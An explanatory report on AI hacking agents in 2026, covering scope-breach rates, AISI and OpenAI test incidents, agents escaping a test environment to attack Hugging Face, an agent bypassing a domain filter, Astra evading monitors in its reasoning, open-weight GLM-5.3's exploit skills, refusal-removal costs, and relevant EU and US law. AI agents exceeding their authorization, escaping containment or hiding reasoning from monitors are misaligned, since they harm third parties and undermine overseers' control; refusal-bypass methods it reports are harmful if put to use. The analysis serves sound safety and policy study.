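The true rate is also uncertain. A result of 0.07% requires at least about 1,300 runs, because one breach in fewer runs would give a higher percentage. If OpenAI saw one breach in about 1,400 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, which would mean about a one-in-three chance of a breach in 100 runs. Even with a perfect score in the same number of runs with safety instructions, the true rate could be up to about 0.2%.

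Agents may exceed their authorization more or less often in real use than in the test. A customer's network can contain many more forbidden systems than a test, its written scope may be ambiguous, and a longer job gives the agent more chances to stray outside that scope. But a working network limit would block many attempts that the honeypot test counts as failures.

Measuring rare breaches in long, realistic tests would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that breaches occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a breach. A successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which developers can afford but few of their customers could.

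### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another laboratory. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evaluation.

AISI had told the agents to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. To measure Sol's underlying skill, AISI had switched off the filters on its security requests. It had also given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

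Besides making downloads through this access, Sol reused an access key that another laboratory's agent had left exposed online, tried to get around an outside service's account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside providers. In another case, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

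Sol was still trying to complete the exercise, and did not choose an outside company as its target. AISI nevertheless judged the actions unsanctioned because they used real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. AISI also accepts that its instructions may have contributed, since it did not tell the agents what they could do with the open internet. A complete scope therefore has to cover the accounts an agent may open, the credentials it may use and the outside services it may rely on, as well as its permitted targets.

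AISI started the evaluation on 25 July, but its security monitoring did not detect unusual data transfers until three days later. Staff then stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

AISI's September results concern supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with a supplier's software to reach the people who install it. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports how often models carried out such attacks on out-of-scope targets without being asked to. A pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI simulated the whole environment, so no outside company was at risk. It had again switched off OpenAI's filters.

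The two models come out in the opposite order on OpenAI's test.

| Share of runs with an out-of-scope attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot test | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AISI's supply-chain test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Skill may explain part of the difference. AISI's percentages count only completed attacks, and Astra is a much better attacker than Sol, so Sol may have attempted attacks in more than 6.3% of runs and failed in some of them. An attempt rate would help to separate the models' tendency to attack from their ability. But skill alone cannot account for Astra's result, because the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested in more than a quarter of its runs.

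The other likely explanation is that obedience learned in one setting did not carry over to another. OpenAI's training addressed the kind of breach that occurred at Hugging Face, where the forbidden target was a separate service. The model may not have generalized that training to tampering with a supplier's software. AISI also tested a pre-release version, which could have behaved differently from the one OpenAI sold.

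These results are for Astra rather than GPT-6 Cyber, which had further training on scope. They still weaken the case for treating 0.07% as a general breach rate, because Astra had a perfect score on the honeypot test but often failed AISI's test. At a breach rate of 29.2% per run, the chance of at least one breach in two runs is about 50%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The worst known case of agents exceeding their authorization happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' attack skills on ExploitGym. The agents had permission to attack only the systems in the test, and OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave them no direct internet access. They found a way out and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

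METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI believed the agents were isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

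According to METR, the agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Some ExploitGym cases may have no solution, so an agent that kept trying had an incentive to look elsewhere. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI has since worked to reduce this tendency in GPT-6 Cyber.

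That incentive also matters in commercial testing, because an agent faces much the same problem when a customer is well defended. If the customer's website has no serious flaw, an honest agent will report that after many hours of failed attempts. An agent trained to value successful exploits may instead look for a way in through a supplier or a neighbouring server. Scope tests therefore need targets with no flaws as well as vulnerable ones.

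Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions, but evidently nobody was reviewing them closely enough to stop the attack.

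OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an internal research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also introduced stricter controls on training and evaluation, and began monitoring all work in which Astra or a model based on it uses tools. The monitoring alerts staff, who can stop a job. A new model must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI uses it internally.

The monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but the reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. These findings are another reason to trust a log of requests over an agent's own account, though they don't mean that Astra hides breaches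 on its own initiative.

OpenAI has also used its cyber models to look for weaknesses in its own containment. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It had authorized these escapes, so they were not breaches, but they suggest that customers may need more than an ordinary virtual machine to contain such a model.

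### Other incidents in 2026

Some of the other incidents began when people connected a test to the internet by mistake. The evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI about one on 29 July. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to match a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation, exploited a basic flaw in it, and then found and used credentials to operate the site.

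Unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, the model had been given false information about where it was. Training it to respect its scope would not have helped much, because it apparently treated the real site as in scope. XBOW's list of permitted domains might not have helped either, since the real site had the same name as the authorized target. Checking ownership before the test could have caught the error, because Irregular could not have published a verification code on a stranger's website.

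Irregular paused the evaluations, and affected third parties were notified. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but the audit was still under way. Irregular also reported related incidents in the same environment with other laboratories' models.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. People with no connection to the test could install it, so the damage was no longer limited to the targets the model had chosen.

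*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

OpenAI had another failure that month, during training rather than evaluation. On 20 September an agent got past a filter on domain lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The agent did far less harm than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The failure matters to testing companies such as XBOW, which also blocks lookups of unapproved domains, although its filter may be built differently and may be harder to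 evade.

It was OpenAI's second training pause in three months. The Insider reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models disconnected from the internet. A commercial testing agent often can't be disconnected, because it has to reach its customer's website over the internet. Its operators must instead restrict it to a list of permitted addresses and rely on whoever writes that list to get it right.

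OpenAI also promised to review how it works with outside evaluators, including how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. Human penetration testers settle much of this in their rules of engagement. In several of the July tests, the evaluators had defined the task more carefully than the limits.

### What the incidents imply for commercial testing products

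All these incidents involved models in laboratories' training and evaluation environments, not in commercial penetration tests. The models were mostly general ones, and in the July tests at OpenAI and AISI the organizers had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards. A finished testing product may use the same kind of model, but it also limits network access, checks commands and has a customer who has agreed to the attack. The figure of 8% of runs in AISI's July test, for example, therefore does not measure how often such products attack strangers.

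Laboratories have had the best-known failures, but that doesn't show that the products are safe. The laboratories' incidents came to light partly because a large company noticed an attack and investigated it, and partly because evaluators were recording the runs. A small business that receives a few stray requests from a testing agent may not notice them among the automated probes that reach most websites. If it does, it may not be able to tell who sent them.

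Testing companies and their customers also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Contracts often make the results of a penetration test confidential, and a vendor that reveals a breach could lose business. A lack of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's agents avoid small out-of-scope actions. It is stronger evidence that they haven't caused a breach on the scale of Hugging Face's, because an attack that large is hard to hide from the victim. Even then, a buyer would need to know how many tests the vendor had run, since a clean record over 50 jobs is much weaker evidence than one over 50,000.

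Vendors could resolve some of this uncertainty with records they already keep. XBOW's proxy logs requests, and Aikido has described its network blocking an agent's out-of-scope request. If each company published how many out-of-scope requests it blocked per 1,000 runs, and how many got through, buyers could compare how often agents attempt them and how often the controls stop them. An outside auditor would need to check the logs, because a vendor that failed to record an attempt would otherwise appear to have the better product.

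## Criminal use and what refusal-free models add to it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. When a criminal uses an agent, the request itself is harmful, so an agent that follows instructions perfectly offers no protection. Criminals were using penetration testers' software long before language models, so there is a record of what happens when the maker of a legitimate attack tool loses control over who uses it.

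### The Cobalt Strike precedent

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for controlling computers after breaking into them. Security testers use it to imitate an intruder who stays in a network for weeks. It runs a small program on each captured computer that contacts the tester's server for instructions. Raphael Mudge released it in 2012, and its current owner, Fortra, checks buyers before selling a licence. Criminals avoided the check by using stolen or cracked copies, which became standard tools for ransomware gangs. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware associated with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

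In March of that year, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security association for the health sector, obtained a court order in New York that let them cut off servers running cracked copies. The UK's National Crime Agency led a week of international police action in June 2024. According to Europol, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies it observed had fallen by 80% over two years.

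Fortra counted copies rather than attacks, and some gangs had already begun to use Sliver, a free tool with similar functions, so the number of victims may have fallen by much less than 80%. Even so, court orders and help from police evidently made one product harder to abuse, more than a decade after its release.

The same approach would work badly against a language model. Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server on the internet, and investigators can identify that server and ask the hosting company to shut it down. A downloaded model can run on a private computer that accepts no outside connections. Police might still find the servers a criminal uses to launch attacks, but closing them would leave the criminal's copy of the model intact.

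### Attacks, forum talk and download counts

In an earlier article on criminals' use of language models, Cisco Talos calls WhiteRabbitNeo "popular among cybercriminals". Talos shows a sample of the model's output but does not describe any attack carried out with the model or say how many criminals use it.

Talos also explains why many criminals would rather trick mainstream models than run uncensored ones. The larger uncensored models, which usually give better results, need more computing power than many users have. Criminals who try to buy a model instead may be cheated. Talos negotiated for access to FraudGPT, a service advertised for writing malware and scams, and received a password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would supposedly fix the login. Other customers had lost money in the same way.

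HexStrike AI is an open-source harness, rather than a model, that connects general language models to more than 150 security tools. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic for large organizations. Some claimed to have succeeded, and some offered apparently vulnerable systems for sale. These posts show interest in the tool but are poor evidence that anyone used it in an attack. Intruders had also exploited one of the flaws before Citrix released a patch, so a compromised NetScaler system does not show that anyone used HexStrike AI.

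Villager, from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, combines a DeepSeek model with a standard collection of testing tools. Straiker, which sells security for AI systems, reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals might adopt Villager as they had adopted Cobalt Strike. Straiker did not document an attack. Downloads of public packages include those by researchers and automated systems that copy every new package, so the number of people who ran Villager could be far lower.

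There is much better evidence for the misuse of a hosted model with its refusals intact. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The operators had told the model that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. This was espionage rather than ordinary crime, but criminals could use the same deception.

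Anthropic could describe that campaign because it ran the model and had records of the sessions. Nobody has such records for a model on a criminal's own computer, and the victim's logs would contain commands without showing what wrote them. The lack of documented attacks with WhiteRabbitNeo is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

Other evidence suggests that criminals had not yet gained much from AI exploits by the summer of 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes the researcher Baker, who thought many of the AI-generated exploits and malware seen in real attacks were poor. He said criminals' skill in using the models had not caught up with their ambitions. In the same article, Roye Bass of Halcyon, a company that fights ransomware, points out that attackers no longer need to buy criminal models or stolen access keys, because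 they can download GLM-5.2 and make a substitute.

### The argument from marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An attack using WhiteRabbitNeo adds to that model's marginal risk only if the attacker could not have done as much damage with something else. People often argue that specialized models without refusals add little risk because attackers nearly always have a substitute. General open-weight models are better at attacking than most specialized ones, and anyone can remove their refusals or download a copy with the refusals already removed.

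The specialized models' results support this. Version 3 of WhiteRabbitNeo solved two of Cybench's 40 tasks, and the first CyberStrike could not start a scan. HexStrike AI and Villager also fit the argument, since both rely on general models for their intelligence.

OpenAI tested a similar argument before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed that somebody would remove the refusals and train the model to attack, so they did both themselves. They used reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag tasks to make gpt-oss as capable at attacks as they could. The trained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level for cyber capability. They concluded that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models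 could do, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The method was sound because it did not count refusals in downloadable weights as a lasting safeguard. But the finding covers only one 2025 model, compared with the others available then. It does not show that later open-weight models would be equally harmless, and by September 2026 the comparison looked very different.

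### GLM-5.3 beside Anthropic's models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and at first offered access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Once Z.ai published them, restricting access to partners no longer protected anyone.

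Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published its findings on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April and kept for vetted users because it could build complete exploits on its own. It concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities of the same kind. Z.ai's own tests compare GLM-5.3 with a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, and show a wider gap.

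| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program, on 100 internal tasks | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Overall ExploitBench score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

The figures from Anthropic's tests come from Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's figures, which nobody had independently verified.

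GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were about equal on ExploitBench, since a difference of six could easily be chance with 410 attempts each. The two ExploitBench rows look inconsistent because Anthropic counted complete exploits, while the overall score evidently gives credit for progress towards one. Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, scored 32% without completing any exploits.

Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time. In Z.ai's timed test, GLM-5.3 had completed 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247. Attackers would therefore still prefer Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest model, but most cannot use it because Anthropic checks who its users are.

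In one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a real browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. Kumari reports that this took less than an hour of human attention and about a day of the model's work. In a second test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model turned them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

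Memory cannot explain the unknown flaws found in the first session, but it did contribute to GLM-5.3's results on a test of finding flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular reviewed the model's successful runs and found that code remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80% of them. Anthropic's security researchers supplied the 20 minutes and the single hour of attention. A beginner might not know which flaws to supply or how to tell whether the exploit worked.

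### How little the refusals cost to remove

The version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai supplies refuses harmful requests, at about the same rate as Anthropic's models according to Tom's Hardware. But Anthropic says these refusals are easy to bypass. The model rejected a plainly malicious cyber request, but complied in 64% of tests when the request was presented as an authorized exercise. Another simple technique raised compliance to 92%, and a version with the refusals removed complied every time.

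Kumari reports that removing the refusal behavior cut the model's refusal rate on two wider sets of harmful requests from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, and left its scientific ability broadly unchanged. Tom's Hardware reports that after removal, GLM-5.3 refused 6% of requests and Flash refused 14%.

Anthropic estimated that removing refusals cost $4,400, for 2,200 hours of graphics processor time. Tom's Hardware attributes this figure to Flash, so the cost for the full model may differ. Only one person has to pay it, because others can then download the altered model. Several developers published altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

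Running the model is a more lasting expense. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs about eight high-end processors, and that generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422 in rent. It concludes that cost may be the biggest obstacle for a lone attacker. The estimate is probably too high for many purposes, because it assumes that the machines generate one stream of text at 100 tokens a second, whereas they can usually serve many requests at once. A commercial host can spread the cost across those requests, and Z.ai's price for the Flash exploit was only $20.40. But a host can monitor its customers, so an attacker who wants privacy has to pay more.

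Irregular ran the unmodified official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Like the general models in the 400-run experiment, GLM-5.3 seems to comply readily when an attack looks like part of an exercise.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells closed models and loses business when customers move to cheaper open-weight ones. It was also considering going public. Tom's Hardware suggests the report may reflect closed laboratories' growing hostility to open weights, but calls this speculation. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open-weight models near the state of the art in cyber skill would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Neither Kumari nor Tom's Hardware quotes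 a reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's findings.

Part of Anthropic's comparison favours its own products almost by definition. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but one of the three attacks required altering the model's weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do to Claude. Anthropic is right that this is a real difference between the two kinds of model. Claude can still be misled, however, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

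The findings on skill have better support because they don't come from Anthropic alone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had published its own assessment on 17 September. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then.

### How far open-weight models lag

Based on its cyber tests as a whole, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models. The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is consistent with this estimate, since the two models were announced about four months apart.

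AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI measured the lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and analysing compiled programs. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber skill to be similar to Opus 4.6's. The higher figure comes from whole attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because the test used few networks, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled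 because it lacked attack skill or because it lost track of a long task.

These estimates may overstate the lag, because AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and their best performance may be somewhat better than it measured. They can also understate the difference in capability, because a lag in months does not measure how much less capable a model is. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. After such a jump, a four-month lag means a much larger difference in capability than it would in a slow year.

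AISI also found that the open models were cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with an open model, which partly offsets its lower skill on short tasks.

For many attackers, the lag is smaller than any of these figures. CAISI's comparison included some American models that only vetted users could obtain. Attackers who would fail the vetting can use only the public versions of closed models, whose safeguards block much advanced attack work, so a freely available model such as GLM-5.3 could be the most useful one they can get.

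### What a ready-made model saves its user

GLM-5.3 strengthens the half of the marginal-risk argument that concerns skilled criminals. If anyone can download a general model that builds browser exploits, a small fine-tune such as CyberStrike adds almost nothing to what these criminals can already do. A group that can run a ransomware operation can also find a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, or pay somebody to make one.

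Less skilled users gain more from having the work done for them. FraudGPT's victims were willing to pay for a finished product even though free uncensored models existed at the time. Baker's remark about attackers' limited skill also suggests that ease of use matters a great deal. Someone who downloads a model still has to connect it to tools and keep it running, which HexStrike AI and Villager automate. A good harness around a general model would probably make a beginner more dangerous than another security fine-tune would.

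Small specialized models are also easier to run privately. Normann and colleagues' model for taking full control of a Linux machine runs on a single consumer graphics card. GLM-5.3 can do much more, but few people can run it privately. For a criminal who already has an ordinary account on a company's machine, the small model might be enough. The comparison with the strongest general model therefore underestimates what specialization can add where hardware is scarce or secrecy matters.

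### Comparing each release only with the last

To judge what a release adds to existing tools, developers normally compare it with the best open-weight model already available. The increase is often small, but small increases compound. If each of ten successive releases raised the number of successful attacks by 10% over the previous one, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

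The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 show how quickly a series of releases can change the picture.

| Open-weight model | Announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, after OpenAI's attack training | August 2025 | Below o3, itself rated below High |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No complete exploit on 41 ExploitBench tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 50 complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts |

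CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2. But in a joint test by the American and British institutes, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this test as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3's results, but Anthropic's tests showed that it did not apply to the next model, GLM-5.3.

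The longer comparison also has a weakness, since it attributes the effects of earlier releases to the newest one. Refusing to publish GLM-5.3 would not have withdrawn GLM-5.2. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what that model adds, while a hospital or government planning its defences needs to know how much easier attacks have become since it last invested in them, whichever release was responsible. A finding of low marginal risk is relevant to the developer's decision, but people often quote it as if it also measured this longer-term change.

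### What defenders gain

Expected harm can also fall after a release, because defenders use the same models. Vetted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and GLM-5.3 discovered browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers reported to the browser's maintainer. An open-weight model lets people excluded by the laboratories' vetting do this work too, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack shows that defenders do benefit.

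How much defenders benefit depends on how quickly discovered flaws are repaired. Flash's exploit combined flaws that were already public, so it would work only on computers whose owners had not installed the updates. When defenders find a flaw first, a company that updates within a day gains, but a small clinic that updates twice a year can lose. Attackers can learn from the published repair where to look, and a model can now turn that information into an exploit within hours. AISI therefore treats the lag between the best closed models and openly available ones as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. It estimated that this lag had shrunk to between four and seven months.

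## Which laws and safety frameworks apply

Governments regulate AI models mainly by size, assuming that the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. This approach suits offensive agents poorly, because a little extra training can turn somebody else's model into an attack model. Older laws on hacking, hacking tools and exports regulate what people do, so they cover more of these agents, but often only after somebody has attacked a computer without permission.

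### The EU's duties for model makers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model and first makes it available in the EU under their own name, including by offering its weights for download. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video.

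Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. These duties don't limit what the model will do for a user.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have heavier duties. They must test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, though a provider can argue that its model is less capable than that figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could designate an unusually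 strong attack model this way, but is unlikely to designate one like CyberStrike.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption applies only if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, a developer that charges for commercial use loses the exemption. DeepHat V1 probably doesn't qualify either, because its licence bans military use.

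The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines are only its own interpretation of the Act, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

### A fine-tune measured against the thresholds

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission judges each case individually, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than one-third as much compute as training the original model.

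A standard approximation shows how far ordinary fine-tuning falls below these thresholds:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

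This is about 500,000 times below 10²⁵, and about 5,000 times below the 10²³ operations that mark a general-purpose model.

The fine-tuning in the example also falls far below the one-third threshold. Alibaba reports training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which by the same formula gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3-32B. To use a third of that, a developer would have to fine-tune the model on 12 trillion tokens, 120,000 times as many as in the example. Freshfields explains that if the developer cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower of these is about 1,700 times the compute used in the example.

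A compute threshold misses specialized models because it measures the compute their makers used, while most of the models' skill comes from a base model that somebody else trained. Removing refusals also takes little compute compared with training the model, but it can change what the model will do for a criminal much more than months of extra training would.

The legal test may cover removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk, since this arguably changes the risk significantly, however little computing it takes. But the Commission's FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold, so somebody who uploads an altered model can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat them as a provider. If it did, they would take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's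 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. People who pass the threshold by modifying other models need only document their own changes.

The maker of the base model keeps its duties whatever others do with the weights. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this also applies when the model ends up in somebody else's product, unless the maker has explicitly excluded the EU market. This could matter a great deal for a model with systemic risk, because a maker can hardly assess the risks of a downloadable model without considering that people will remove its refusals.

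It matters less for Qwen3-32B, which falls just below 10²⁵ by the estimate above, so Alibaba probably has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. Because Alibaba released the model in April 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. In this example, nobody in the chain has a duty under the Act to test whether the model can break into a computer.

When a laboratory fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Whatever duties apply to OpenAI's general models therefore also apply to the cyber models built from them. Cosine also gave Kimi K2.6 attack training, but Cosine almost certainly has no provider duties because it started from another company's weights.

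A vendor such as XBOW that builds a product around a general model has duties for the product rather than the model. The Act's strictest product rules cover listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and penetration testing is not on the list.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers under nearly identical definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's presumptive threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

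California's SB 53 requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also passes the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of risks from its internal use of its models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first of the three to require an annual outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Audits begin in 2028 in the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

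Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This excludes most sellers of testing agents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model, because the bill counts the compute of the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. But the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the frontier model threshold, so it appears not to cover a small company that fine-tunes another developer's model.

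The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs an agent step by step, the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does.

Even OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under these definitions, because it hurt nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only exploited flaws in its software.

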